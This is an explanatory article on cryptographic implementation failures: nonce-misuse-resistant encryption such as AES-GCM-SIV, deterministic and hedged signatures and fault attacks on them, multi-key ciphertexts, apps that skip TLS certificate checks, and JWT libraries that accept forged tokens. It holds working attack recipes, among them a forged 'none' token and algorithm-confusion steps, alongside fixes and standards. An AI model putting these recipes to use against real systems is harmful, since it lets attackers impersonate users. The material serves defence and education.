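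For a message of p blocks without associated data, AES-GCM needs p + 1 AES calls, and AES-GCM-SIV with 128-bit keys needs p + 5. Both need the same number of field multiplications. A 16-byte message therefore takes six AES calls with AES-GCM-SIV instead of two, but a 16-kilobyte message takes 1,029 instead of 1,025. These counts are a poor guide to speed on large processors, which run many AES calls in parallel. Gueron and colleagues report that on such processors AES-GCM-SIV encrypts at about two-thirds of the speed of AES-GCM and decrypts messages over a couple of kilobytes only 5% slower.

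Encryption is slower because the sender must read the whole message to compute the tag before encrypting the first block. The receiver already has the tag and can decrypt and authenticate in one pass.

Any scheme with the full guarantee requires the sender to make a second pass over the message. If a scheme sent the first ciphertext block before reading the last message block, two messages with the same beginning and the same nonce would produce the same first ciphertext block. This would reveal more than whether the complete messages were equal. AES-GCM-SIV therefore can't encrypt a stream as it arrives.

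AES-GCM-SIV also adds a condition for the receiver, whose program must decrypt the message before checking it and withhold the result until the tag matches. This is because AES-GCM-SIV authenticates the message itself, whereas AES-GCM authenticates the ciphertext, which a program can check before decrypting anything. Gueron and colleagues warn that large messages may not fit in memory, which would tempt developers to release unchecked text.

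The amount of data one key can safely encrypt is also limited, though the limits are generous. With random nonces, a key can protect 2⁶⁴ messages of up to 128 KiB before the attacker's advantage reaches 2⁻³², whereas NIST caps AES-GCM at 2³² messages. If a program may use each nonce up to 256 times, the limit is 2⁶¹ messages of 16 KiB. At 1,024 uses, it falls to 2⁵⁷. A program that always used the same nonce would also use the same pair of derived keys, which would reduce the limit to about 2⁴⁸ blocks in total, or 4.5 petabytes. The specification recommends random nonces and advises against a policy of using a fixed nonce.

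### Weaker guarantees for streams

A device with little memory can't hold a long message for two passes, so designers looked for a guarantee that one-pass schemes, called online schemes, could provide. Under the definition that Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed in 2012, a repeated nonce reveals how many leading blocks two messages share, but nothing about what follows the first difference, not even whether both messages end the same way. Andreeva, Bogdanov and colleagues (2013), in *Parallelizable (Authenticated) Online Ciphers*, promised "reasonable security" and "no disaster even if nonce reused". Vizár (2016), in *Online AE and Nonce Misuse-Resistance*, counted 17 first-round entries in CAESAR, an international competition for authenticated encryption, that claimed online misuse resistance or a variant of it.

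Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues (2015) argued in *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance* that these online schemes should not be called misuse-resistant. Suppose a program repeats its nonce and encrypts text chosen by the attacker followed directly by a secret. With 16-byte blocks, the attacker supplies 15 bytes, so the first block ends with the first byte of the secret. The attacker then supplies the same 15 bytes followed by a guess. If the first ciphertext block is the same as before, the guess is right. The attacker repeats the process with 14 bytes to find the second byte of the secret, and so on. A 16-byte secret takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas full misuse resistance would force the attacker to guess all 16 bytes at once.

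The attacker needs both a repeated nonce and control over the text before the secret. This is plausible on the web, where a malicious page can choose the address in a request and the browser adds the cookie after it. Nonce reuse still does far less damage to online schemes than to AES-GCM, so the designers' promise of "no disaster" was fair for many messages, but not for requests like this. *Linking Online Misuse-Resistant Authenticated Encryption and Blockwise Attack Models* (Endignoux and Vizár, 2017) later found the online definition almost equivalent to older ones in which the attacker sees each ciphertext block before choosing the next message block. This makes the definition look less arbitrary, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

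Hoang and colleagues also objected that the cipher's block size determined what leaked, and that the definition did not require decryption to work in one pass. They proposed letting the user divide a message into segments. In their STREAM construction, each segment gets its own tag, and its nonce combines a value for the whole stream, the segment's number and a flag showing whether it is the last segment. A 1 GiB file split into 64 KiB segments has 16,384 tags, and the receiver can safely release each segment after checking its tag. An attacker can't reorder the segments or cut off the end unnoticed. But the developer must still use a new stream value, or a new key, for every file.

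In 2019 the CAESAR judges' first choice for "defense in depth" was Deoxys-II, which makes two passes and has full misuse resistance. Their second choice was COLM, an online scheme, so the dispute remained unsettled.

### Computing the nonce of a signature

A signer already has a secret, the private key, and can use it to compute nonces that outsiders can't predict. RFC 6979, which Thomas Pornin wrote in 2013, specifies how to do this for ECDSA. The signer feeds the private key d and the message hash h into a generator based on HMAC, a keyed hash, and takes as many bits as the group order n has. If the resulting nonce k is not between 1 and n − 1, the generator produces another.

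Different message hashes give unrelated nonces, and signing the same message again gives the same signature, so an attacker learns nothing new. The generator also avoids bias by discarding values outside the valid range. For P-521, it joins two 512-bit outputs and keeps 521 bits, which avoids the nine zero bits that exposed keys in PuTTY's home-made version. Signers can switch without coordinating with anyone because existing ECDSA verifiers accept these deterministic signatures. Developers can also test their code better by comparing its signatures with published examples, which is impossible when every correct signature is different.

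EdDSA, which Bernstein, Duif and colleagues introduced in 2011, makes the computed nonce part of the scheme. The signer hashes a random seed to get two secrets, a number d and a string z. The public key is A = dG. To sign a message m, the signer computes

k = H(z, m) mod n,

R = kG,

e = H(R, A, m) mod n,

s = k + ed mod n,

and sends (R, s). The verifier checks that sG = R + eA. In Ed25519, the usual version, H has 512 bits of output and n has 253, so reducing the hash mod n leaves a negligible bias.

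Both methods still need good random numbers once, to make the private key. They also require every part of the program to interpret the message the same way. The elliptic library violated this condition by converting two messages to the same bytes for the nonce but to different numbers for h. It is also dangerous to use one private key, with the same nonce computation, for both ECDSA and a scheme with EdDSA's signing equation, because signing one message in both schemes gives an attacker two equations in two unknowns, the nonce k and the private key d.

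### Faults and hedged nonces

Computing the nonce helps an attacker who can make the signer's hardware miscalculate. Suppose the attacker has a device sign the same EdDSA message twice and disturbs the second calculation after k is ready, so that e becomes e′. Since k is the same both times, subtracting the results gives

d = (s − s′)/(e − e′) mod n.

For example, let n = 97, d = 23 and k = 10. With e = 15, the signature has s = 10 + 345 ≡ 64 (mod 97). If a fault flips one bit and turns e into e′ = 11, then s′ = 10 + 253 ≡ 69. Subtracting s′ from s cancels k and leaves 4d ≡ 64 − 69 ≡ 92, so the attacker gets d = 23. The attacker has to work out e′, but can try each possible single-bit error. If each signature used a fresh random k, the subtraction would not cancel it.

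In *Attacking Deterministic Signature Schemes using Fault Attacks*, Poddebniak, Somorovsky and colleagues (2018) described practical attacks on EdDSA using Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. They concluded that TLS, SSH and IPsec were not vulnerable to these attacks. Those protocols sign fresh values from each connection, so an attacker can't easily get two signatures on one message. Smart cards and hardware wallets are more exposed, because a thief can make the device sign the same message repeatedly.

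Checking each signature before releasing it catches only some faults. If a fault changes the message in memory after the device computes k, the device produces a valid signature on the changed message. The check passes because verification does not reveal how the device chose k.

Hedged signatures compute the nonce from the private key, the message and fresh random data. If the random number generator works, signing the same message twice gives different nonces, and the fault attack above fails. If the generator always returns zero, the signatures become deterministic, and an attacker still needs a way to cause faults. OpenSSL's ordinary ECDSA signing has computed nonces this way for years.

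Hedged signing has two small drawbacks compared with deterministic signing. Published examples can test a hedged signer only if the test can set the random input. A malicious device could also choose its "random" data so that its signatures gradually leak the private key. If the nonces were deterministic, an auditor with a copy of the key could detect this.

### A public key from the caller

An EdDSA signer needs the public key A to compute e. Recomputing A from d nearly doubles the time to sign, so some libraries let the caller supply it. If an attacker can get a program to sign the same message twice, once with the correct A and once with another value, e differs between the signatures. R stays the same because k depends only on z and m. The attacker can then compute d with the formula from the fault attack, without causing a hardware fault.

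The Rust library ed25519-dalek had this weakness before version 2 because it let programs assemble a key pair from a private key and a public key that did not belong together. RustSec calls such interfaces inherently unsafe in its advisory. A library can remove the need for callers to supply matching keys by deriving the public key from the private key once and storing the two together where callers can't replace the public key.

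### One ciphertext, several keys

Nonce-misuse resistance doesn't guarantee that a ciphertext decrypts under only one key. SIV's security theorem applies only to attackers who don't know the key, so it doesn't cover an attacker who builds a ciphertext from keys they chose.

The toy field used earlier for AES-GCM shows how this works. One key has H = 6 and mask M = 7. Let a second have H = 3 and M = 1, with L = 4 for both. The attacker wants a ciphertext block C whose tag is the same under both keys:

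C × 6² ⊕ 4 × 6 ⊕ 7 = C × 3² ⊕ 4 × 3 ⊕ 1.

The solution is C = 6, which gives the tag 5 on both sides. Each extra key adds one equation, and each extra ciphertext block adds one unknown, so a message of about 1,000 blocks can be valid under 1,000 keys.

*Partitioning Oracle Attacks* (Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart, 2021) shows how to recover passwords using ciphertexts that are valid under many keys. Suppose a server derives its key from a password on a list of one million. An attacker computes the key for each password and makes ciphertexts that are each valid under 1,000 of those keys. If the server accepts one, its password is in that group of 1,000. The attacker needs at most 1,000 messages to find the group and about ten more to find the password by repeatedly halving the group. Testing one password at a time would take up to a million messages.

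AES-GCM-SIV has the same weakness. An attacker who knows the keys can run AES backwards from a chosen tag to find the polynomial value that each key requires. The value's top bit must be 0, which rules out about half the keys for any given tag, but an attacker with a long list of keys can build a ciphertext that decrypts under the rest. In 2016 Daniel Bleichenbacher found a related problem in an early version, where an attacker who controlled the key could force the authentication key to zero. Gueron and colleagues fixed that by deriving a new authentication key for each nonce, but this doesn't tie the ciphertext to one key.

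An encryption scheme is key-committing if it is infeasible to create a ciphertext that decrypts successfully under more than one key. One simple method is to send a 32-byte hash derived from the key with each message and have the receiver check it before decrypting. Finding two keys with the same hash is infeasible, so an attacker can test only one password with each message. Developers who use random keys known only to honest parties don't need this protection against password guessing, but developers can't tell from the usual encryption interface when they do need it.

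### Adoption

Deterministic and hedged signatures have spread more easily than misuse-resistant encryption, probably because the verifier doesn't have to change. NIST approved EdDSA and deterministic ECDSA in its 2023 signature standard. Version 1.24 of the Go programming language, released in February 2025, produces deterministic ECDSA signatures when the caller supplies no source of randomness. In 2024, NIST standardized ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its default is hedged signing, and deterministic signing is optional. OpenSSL used the same default when it added ML-DSA in April 2025.

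Dan Harkins wrote the internet specification of AES-SIV in 2008, but uptake was slow. In *AES SIV mode for key wrapping?*, Harkins (2015) insisted that this had nothing to do with its security, and pointed out that AES-SIV had a proof while the usual AES key-wrapping method did not. Network Time Security, a 2020 standard for setting clocks securely, requires AES-SIV. In *Introducing Miscreant*, Arcieri presented a library of misuse-resistant encryption soon after KRACK, and recommended it for stored data and for encrypting keys. He doubted that it suited Wi-Fi, because encryption would be slower.

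OpenSSL added AES-GCM-SIV in 2023. In May 2024, the listing for RustCrypto's Rust implementation showed about 190,000 downloads a month and 706 dependent packages, only 43 of which depended on it directly. Automated builds inflate download counts, and most of those packages' developers presumably didn't choose the cipher themselves. Go 1.24 instead added a function that generates a random AES-GCM nonce and attaches it to the ciphertext. Developers who use it don't have to supply a nonce or switch to a new cipher, but NIST's cap on random nonces still applies.

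NIST has not standardized AES-SIV or AES-GCM-SIV. It took comments until July 2026 on wGCM, a wider variant of GCM, but wGCM would presumably still fail badly if a program reused a nonce.

A separate NIST project could lead to misuse-resistant encryption. NIST's *Accordion Requirements* (2025) describes an accordion, a mode that turns a block cipher into a cipher for messages of many lengths. Changing any bit of the message changes the whole ciphertext unpredictably, as if the message were one large block. Rogaway and Shrimpton earlier proved that such a cipher can provide the same kind of security as SIV if the sender appends zeros to the message before encrypting and the receiver rejects any ciphertext that decrypts without them. The nonce can serve as the tweak, an extra public input. ExecutiveGov lists authenticated encryption, storage encryption and key wrapping among the planned uses.

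In June 2025 NIST (2025) proposed three accordions based on an existing design, HCTR2. Two would have ordinary birthday-bound limits, one using AES and the other a 256-bit block cipher. The third would use AES but allow more data. In NIST's *Pre-draft Public Comments on SP 800-197A* (2025), the US National Security Agency called HCTR2 "a reasonable choice", while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the output can never be shorter than one full block. As of March 2026, NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* still listed only the call for comments, with no draft standard. Until NIST finishes a standard, developers who may use only NIST-approved encryption have to keep their AES-GCM nonces unique.

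## Apps that skip certificate checks

Strong encryption and unique nonces don't protect data if a program negotiates its encryption key with an attacker. In TLS, the program that opens the connection, called the client, has to validate the server's certificate to establish who is at the other end. Web browsers generally do this correctly, but in 2012 researchers found that many other programs, including a major bank's Android app, accepted certificates that any attacker could make or buy.

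### What a client has to verify

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named server, such as bank.example. The signer is usually a certificate authority (CA), an organization that vouches for the link between names and keys. Each client has a list of CAs that it trusts, and Android's list had 138 entries in June 2020. When a connection starts, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, so an attacker can't simply copy the bank's certificate. The client must then check three things:

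1. **Chain of trust.** The CA that signed the server's certificate may itself hold a certificate from a higher CA. The client follows these signatures upward until it reaches a CA on its list. It also checks that every signer along the way had permission to act as a CA, because otherwise the owner of any ordinary certificate could sign one for the bank.
2. **Dates.** No certificate in the chain may have expired.
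3. **Host name.** The name in the server's certificate must match the name that the program asked for.

Full validation has further steps, such as finding out whether the CA has revoked the certificate.

Suppose a phone joins a Wi-Fi hotspot run by an attacker. When an app looks up bank.example, the hotspot replies with the address of the attacker's computer. If the app skips the chain check, the attacker can use a self-signed certificate, which is one they write for bank.example and sign with their own key. If the app skips the name check, the attacker can use a genuine certificate for a domain they own. Either way, the app sends the password to the attacker, who decrypts it, opens a separate connection to the real bank and relays messages in both directions, so the app appears to the customer to work normally.

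| Attacker's certificate | Client skips the chain check | Client skips the name check | Client skips both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed, right name | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Self-signed, wrong name | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| From a trusted CA, wrong name | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

Checking only the name or only the issuer gives almost no protection against such an attacker. Anyone can put any name in a certificate they sign themselves, and anyone with a domain can get a genuine certificate for it.

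### Payment software that trusted any server

In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues diverted connections from programs other than browsers to a laptop that posed as the real server and presented the three certificates in the table. The third certificate was genuine but issued for a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. If a program connected anyway, the researchers read its source code or reverse-engineered it to find out why.

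The programs that failed included Chase's banking app for Android, the instant messengers Trillian and AIM, and Amazon's Java library for managing rented servers. Code from Amazon and PayPal that online shops used to send customers' payment details also failed, as did most payment modules for four popular shopping carts. The researchers chose which programs to test and gave no overall failure rate, so the study shows how validation fails without establishing how common the failures are.

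Most of the programs called TLS libraries that worked correctly, but the interfaces of those libraries were easy to misread:

- OpenSSL could report a successful connection even though the certificate had failed the chain check. The program had to call a second function to learn about the failure, and Trillian never called it.
- GnuTLS returned a negative number for some errors but zero for others, including an untrusted signer. Lynx, a text-only browser, looked for the reason only when the number was negative.
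- Java offered one interface that checked host names and a lower-level one that didn't. The warning about this was deep inside a reference guide.

The Java problem spread through several layers of software. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a library for web requests, used the lower-level interface without adding its own name check. XFire, a toolkit for online services, used HttpClient, and Amazon's server library used XFire, so a developer who used Amazon's library was three layers away from the missing check. HttpClient's maintainers added the check in version 4, but years later XFire still came with version 3. *Network Communication Requirements*, a rulebook that the security firm LAC wrote after Android 9 was released in 2018, warns developers about the same gap in Java's SSLSocket.

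Other programs had a check that didn't work. Apache Libcloud, a Python library for renting servers, searched for the certificate's name anywhere within the requested name. The owner of oogle.com could therefore pose as google.com. In Chase's app, the validation function returned before reaching the line that checked the certificate. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that a developer added the early return temporarily and forgot to remove it.

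### When "true" means 1

Amazon and PayPal both made a mistake with cURL, a widely used library for fetching data from servers. It has two options for certificate validation. CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER turns the chain check on or off, and its default is true. CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST looks like a similar switch but takes a number:

- 0 turns the name check off.
- 1 checks only that the certificate contains a name.
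- 2, the default, checks that the name matches the server.

Amazon's developers set both options to true in PHP, which converts true to 1 when a function expects a number. This replaced one option's safe default of 2 and disabled the check they meant to enable. Their code would have been secure if they had left that option at its default.

PayPal's developers made the same mistake while fixing another one. An earlier version of their payment code set both options to false, and the version they released on 27 April 2012 set both to true.

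| Chain option | Name option | Used by | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False (0) | PayPal, before the fix | Any self-signed certificate |
| True | True (1) | PayPal, after the fix; Amazon | A genuine certificate for any domain |
| False | 2 | A PayPal module in the ZenCart shopping cart | A self-signed certificate with the right name |
| True | 2 | Google's payment module for the osCommerce shopping cart | A genuine certificate for that server |

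PayPal's fix made the attack slightly harder because the attacker now needed a certificate from a CA. A developer who tested the new version with a self-signed certificate would have seen it correctly refuse to connect.

Georgiev and colleagues called this interface "almost perversely bad". cURL's maintainer, Stenberg (2012), wrote in a mailing-list post named after the paper, *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, that the criticism seemed to rest entirely on this one option. It did, but developers at two large payment companies had tried to turn the check on with that option and failed. cURL could have caught the mistake by treating the value 1 as an error, because few programs need to know only that a certificate contains some name. Georgiev and colleagues wanted libraries to spell out the consequences of each setting, for example with the question "Anyone can impersonate the server.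 Ok or not?"

### Test code that reached customers

Also in 2012, a German team led by Sascha Fahl scanned 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 1,074 of them (8.0%) contained code that accepted every certificate or every host name. An app may contain such code without ever running it, as Jon Oberheide of Duo Security pointed out in Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, so the team also examined 100 apps in detail. The apps it confirmed as vulnerable had between 40 million and 185 million users in total.

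Fahl, Harbach and colleagues then tested iPhone apps in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013). Apple inspects every app before it appears in the App Store, so they wanted to know whether these apps were any safer. They installed 1,009 popular free apps and intercepted their connections. Of the 697 that sent encrypted traffic, 98 (14%) accepted a false certificate and exposed sensitive information. Many of the others refused to connect but didn't explain why. Only 58 warned the user about the certificate, while 254 showed an unhelpful message, such as an error about the login details.

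To find out why developers disabled the checks, the team contacted the 78 developers behind 82 vulnerable Android and iPhone apps. Half of them replied, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had used test servers with self-signed certificates, turned validation off to get rid of the errors, and released the app with that code still in it. Two of these five didn't see the danger even after the researchers had explained it. One of them had recorded the app's traffic with the network analysis program Wireshark and correctly found that it was encrypted. But Wireshark only records traffic, so the test could not show what would happen if someone impersonated the server.

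Other developers wanted their finished apps to accept self-signed certificates, because certificate authorities charged for theirs or because customers' servers used self-signed ones. One app accepted every certificate because some users' blogs had self-signed ones, which also put its other users at risk. Several iPhone developers had written no validation code and were upset to learn that a framework they relied on had disabled the check.

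A developer can use a self-signed certificate safely by pinning it, which means storing its fingerprint in the app and accepting no other certificate. Seven of the developers did this with the researchers' help but said they would not have known how to do it alone. Turning validation off, by contrast, took only a code snippet from a web forum.

Three months after the warnings, 21 of the 78 developers had fixed their apps, 51 had not, and six apps had disappeared from the stores. The paper's unfixed share of 73.1% includes those six. Among the 14 developers who gave interviews, nine fixed their apps, compared with 12 of the other 64. The researchers' help probably explains part of this difference, though developers who agreed to an interview may also have cared more about the problem. Fourteen interviews are too few to estimate how common each reason was.

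### Settings instead of code

Fahl and colleagues concluded that simpler libraries and more education would not solve the problem. They proposed that app developers stop writing validation code and let the operating system validate every certificate. Developers would list any exceptions, such as pinned certificates, in a settings file. For testing, they could turn validation off for one app on their own phone, so forgetting to turn it back on would not affect anyone else.

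Google introduced something similar, the Network Security Configuration, in Android 7 in August 2016. It is a file in which the developer can pin certificates, add or remove trusted CAs, and permit unencrypted HTTP. A separate section for test certificates works only in debug versions of an app, which Google Play, Android's app store, does not publish.

Google also made the defaults stricter. Apps written for Android 7 or later no longer trust CAs that the phone's user has added, and apps written for Android 9 or later can't use HTTP unless the developer allows it. Each default applies only if the developer declares that the app targets that version or a later one, so Google Play gradually raised the minimum target version. By November 2019, new apps and updates had to target at least Android 9.

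Developers could still write their own validation code, and a function that accepted every certificate could make the pins in the settings file useless. Google therefore announced in 2016 and 2017 that Google Play would block apps whose code accepts any certificate, accepts any host name, or ignores certificate errors in web pages shown inside the app.

### What developers did with the new settings

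Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, tested how well these measures worked. By March 2020, they had downloaded 1,335,322 free apps updated since Android 7. About 7% of the apps (99,212) had their own network security settings. In 88.87% of those apps, these settings were less secure than the defaults.

That percentage covers only apps with a settings file, and most of their developers wanted to change the defaults, since a developer who is happy with the defaults doesn't need a file. Nearly all the weakened files permitted HTTP, which lets an app make some connections without TLS but doesn't turn off the certificate check when the app uses TLS. About 8.7% of the apps with settings files trusted CAs added by the user. This is less risky than accepting any certificate, because an attacker must first get a CA certificate onto the phone.

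Permitting HTTP can still do serious harm. In a random sample of 20 apps that allowed it, Oltrogge and colleagues found 13 that sent user data unencrypted. Most of this was advertising, tracking and debugging data, but a smart home app and a school app sent usernames and passwords. In 8,935 apps, the permission covered servers that also offered valid HTTPS, so developers often had no need to allow HTTP.

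Some of these settings came from other companies' instructions. The documentation for MoPub, an advertising library, included a snippet that allowed HTTP everywhere except on the placeholder domain example.com. At least 1,609 apps contained this snippet with the placeholder unchanged. *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020), an earlier study of 16,332 apps, found that several popular libraries required developers to weaken their settings.

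Few developers used the file to strengthen security. Only 663 apps pinned certificates, even though pinning no longer required any code. Android's development tools recommend a backup pin in case the first certificate has to be replaced. Some developers got around this by entering a dummy value beginning "AAAAAA" or a copy of the first pin with one character changed. More apps, 10,085 in all, used the section for test certificates. But the released versions of 41 apps trusted a traffic interception tool's certificate, much like the test code that Fahl and colleagues had found seven years earlier.

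### What the app store let through

Oltrogge and colleagues also submitted test apps containing 18 variants of unsafe validation code to Google Play. The store blocked two of the variants. One ignored every certificate error in web pages shown inside the app, and the other included an old version of ACRA, a crash-reporting library. The store accepted a function that performed no validation, even when the researchers named it TrustAllTrustManager. It also accepted functions that allowed any host name, as well as the code for ignoring web page errors once the researchers had put it behind a debugging switch.

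The insecure code in ACRA could never run in the test app, while much of the code that the store accepted ran every time. Google has not published how its checks work, but this pattern suggests that they searched for particular known code rather than testing what an app would do with a bad certificate. Eighteen uploads can't show how many unsafe apps the store blocks overall, but in 2020 it missed simple examples of code that Google had promised to reject.

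### Which counts can be compared

Oltrogge and colleagues scanned a random sample of 15,000 published apps with a tool called CryptoGuard to see how much unsafe code remained. It flagged 5,511 (36.7%). The researchers describe this as in line with the 2012 results, but the German team's figure was 8.0%. That team used a different tool and sampled popular apps, so the two percentages are not enough to determine whether Android apps became more or less safe.

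| Study | Apps | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahl's team, 2012 | 13,500 popular free Android apps | Code accepting any certificate or any name | 8.0% |
| Fahl and colleagues, 2013 | 697 iPhone apps with encrypted traffic | Data exposed in a live attack | 14% |
| SMV-Hunter, a scanning tool, 2014 | 23,418 Android apps | Suspicious code | 6.2% |
| SMV-Hunter, 2014 | The same apps | Suspicious code that a live test confirmed | 3.1% |
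| CryptoGuard's developers, 2019 | 6,181 Android apps | Unsafe certificate-checking code | 25.3% |
| Oltrogge and colleagues, 2021 | 15,000 random Android apps | Unsafe certificate-checking code | 34.7% |

The last two rows are the most comparable because both scans used CryptoGuard to look for the same kind of code. The later scan found a higher share, but the samples differ, so this is weak evidence of an increase. It is better evidence that such code remained common after Google Play said it would block it.

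Neither scan shows how many apps an attacker could exploit. CryptoGuard doesn't test whether an app runs the code it flags, and it can't tell the developer's code from library code. In the SMV-Hunter study, live tests confirmed that only half of the flagged apps were vulnerable. A 2017 study of network traffic from 7,258 Android apps found custom validation of any kind, safe or unsafe, in just 2%. The share of vulnerable apps was therefore probably well below a third, even in 2020. The apps in the newest scan are more than six years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to apps in 2026.

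## How JSON Web Token libraries accepted forged tokens

A server has to recognize a logged-in user on every request. Many servers do this with a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text that the server signs at login and the client sends back with each later request. In 2015, the security researcher Tim McLean reported in *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* that many JWT libraries accepted tokens that anyone could forge. The signature algorithms were sound, but the libraries let the sender of a token choose among them.

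### Header, claims and signature

A token has three parts, separated by periods. The header names the signature algorithm, for example `{"alg":"HS256"}`. The claims describe the user, for example `{"user":"ana"}`, and often include the time of issue. The signature covers the header and the claims. Each part is encoded in base64url, which uses only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. Base64url doesn't encrypt the token, so anyone who holds it can read or change the claims, and only the signature check can detect a change.

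HS256 uses HMAC, a keyed hash, so its "signature" is an authentication tag. Anyone who can check an HS256 token can also create one, as Tervoort (2023) notes in *Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens*. RS256 uses an RSA key pair, and only the owner of the private key can create a token. A company whose login server issues tokens for many other services therefore has a good reason to choose RS256.

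When Ana logs in, the server checks her password and gives her a signed token with the claim `{"user":"ana"}`. On her next request, the server verifies the signature and treats the sender as Ana without asking for the password again. An attacker who can make a valid token with the claim `{"user":"admin"}` can therefore act as admin without a password.

### Two ways to forge a token

Most of the libraries McLean examined offered a function of the form `verify(token, key)`. It had no parameter for the algorithm, so it read the algorithm's name from the token's header. But the function had not yet verified the header, where an attacker can write anything.

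The JWT standards define an algorithm called "none" for tokens that something else already protects. An attacker could send this:

```
eyJhbGciOiJub25lIn0.eyJ1c2VyIjoiYWRtaW4ifQ.
```

The first part decodes to `{"alg":"none"}` and the second to `{"user":"admin"}`. Nothing follows the last period because the signature is empty. Some libraries reported that this token had a valid signature.

Most libraries then began to refuse "none" whenever the caller supplied a key. McLean approved, but objected that the sender could still choose among the other algorithms. His other attack, usually called algorithm confusion, exploits that choice against a server that expects RS256:

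1. Get the server's public key, which is often published.
2. Write a header that names HS256, and claims that name the administrator.
3. Compute the HMAC of both parts, using the text of the public key as the secret.
4. Send the token with this value as its signature.

The server calls `verify(token, public_key)` as usual. The library reads "HS256", treats the public key as a shared secret, computes the same HMAC and accepts the token. According to McLean, the hardest part of the attack is matching the server's copy of the key exactly, since one extra line break changes the result. But an attacker can usually try several formats.

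For a server that expects RS256 and passes its public key to a vulnerable library, the header decides how hard forgery is:

| Algorithm in the header | What the library does | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| RS256 | Checks an RSA signature | The private key |
| HS256 | Computes an HMAC with the public key as the secret | The public key |
| none | Checks nothing | Nothing |

HMAC prevents forgery only if its key is secret, and the library ran it with a public key. The attack did not require a flaw in HMAC or RSA. To prevent both attacks, the verifier must choose the algorithm before it reads the token and use each key with only one algorithm. Accepting "none" violates the first rule, and algorithm confusion violates both. A list of permitted algorithms does not prevent algorithm confusion if it contains both RS256 and HS256 and the server uses the same key for either.

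Ordinary tests miss both faults. The library accepts genuine tokens, and it rejects an RS256 token if a tester changes "ana" to "admin" without changing the header.

### Correct verification

A server can meet both conditions by storing the algorithm next to the key. The header may contain a key ID, `kid`, which the server uses to find the right entry:

```
trusted = { "key-1": (RS256, public_key) }

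function verify(token):
    header, claims, signature = split(token)
    if header.kid is not in trusted: reject
    algorithm, key = trusted[header.kid]
    if header.alg != algorithm: reject
    if not valid(algorithm, key, header + "." + claims, signature): reject
    return claims
```

The sender still chooses the key ID, but can only pick a key that the server already trusts, and the server's entry for that key sets the algorithm. No entry has the algorithm "none", and the server rejects a token that names key-1 and HS256 because the entry for key-1 lists a different algorithm. McLean proposed dropping `alg` from the standard because the key ID makes it unnecessary.

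If one login server issues tokens for several services, each service must check both that a token's signature is valid and that the token names that service as its intended audience. Otherwise, a dishonest service that receives a user's token could use it to log in to another service as that user.

### Replies from libraries and the IETF

McLean wrote to library maintainers before he published. In a 9 March 2015 email, reproduced in *04 01 15 Transparency* (2015), he said he didn't have time to check every library and asked the recipient to check their own. A 1 April message on a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2015) linked to fixes for node-jsonwebtoken and PyJWT, but the sender knew of none for php-jwt or jsjwt. Threatpost (2015) reported that PyJWT's maintainer had added support for a list of permitted algorithms.

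The IETF responded in February 2020 with RFC 8725, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020). The RFC requires libraries to let the caller specify the permitted algorithms and to use no others. Each key must be used with exactly one algorithm, and the library must check this every time it uses the key. The RFC also forbids using a memorable password as an HS256 key, because an attacker who has one token can test guesses against it offline.

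The same authors, Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), are revising the RFC under the same title. Their draft of 21 August 2026 adds attacks discovered since 2020. For example, some libraries had a list of forbidden algorithms that included "none", but ignored capitalization when they later read the algorithm's name. An attacker could write "noNE", which was not on the list, and the library would treat the token as unsigned. The draft therefore recommends listing allowed algorithms instead of forbidden ones.

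The 2020 RFC called "none" "perfectly acceptable" for tokens that TLS protects end to end, but the revision drops that passage. The July 2026 draft by Sheffer and colleagues only advised libraries against accepting "none" unless the caller asks for it. The August draft prohibits them from doing so.

*JOSE*, a separate IETF draft (Madden, 2026), proposes deprecating the "none" algorithm altogether. An existing rule already forbade libraries to accept unsigned tokens by default, yet Madden cites a website that lists 17 public reports of software doing so by mistake. The draft itself lists ten, with identifiers from 2017 to 2023. Three are rated critical in severity and five high. These reports show that the rule failed repeatedly, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many libraries and applications got it right. Madden accepts that deprecation may break a few legitimate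 uses, such as unsigned identity tokens sent over TLS, but considers this a minor drawback.

### The same flaws in 2026

Authlib, a Python library for logins, began accepting unsigned tokens that it had previously rejected. GitHub's *GHSA-7WC2-QXGW-G8GG* (March 2026) reports that a user upgraded from version 1.5.2 and found that a forged token with "none" as its algorithm and an empty signature now passed. The key in the advisory's demonstration is marked for RS256, which was enough information to reject the token. The user noticed the fault only because they had kept a test with a forged token, which few developers would think to write. Version 1.6.7 fixed it.

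Hono, a JavaScript web framework, had a form of algorithm confusion. It used the algorithm stored with the key if there was one, and otherwise used the one named in the token's header. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-22818* notes that published keys commonly omit the algorithm, which the standard allows. Devansh's *HonoJS JWT/JWKS Algorithm Confusion* describes this flaw and another, in which a default algorithm could let attackers forge tokens if a developer had misconfigured the application. GitHub published advisories for both flaws on 13 January 2026.

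The fixes changed Hono's interface. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22817*, developers must now name the algorithm when they check tokens with a single configured key. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22818* adds that the code for published key sets requires a list of permitted public-key algorithms, which excludes HS256. Eleven years earlier, McLean had recommended making the algorithm a required parameter. An optional parameter protects only developers who know to use it. In 2024, for instance, Authlib let attackers use any public key as an HMAC secret unless the developer had specified an algorithm, according to an advisory in GitLab's database.

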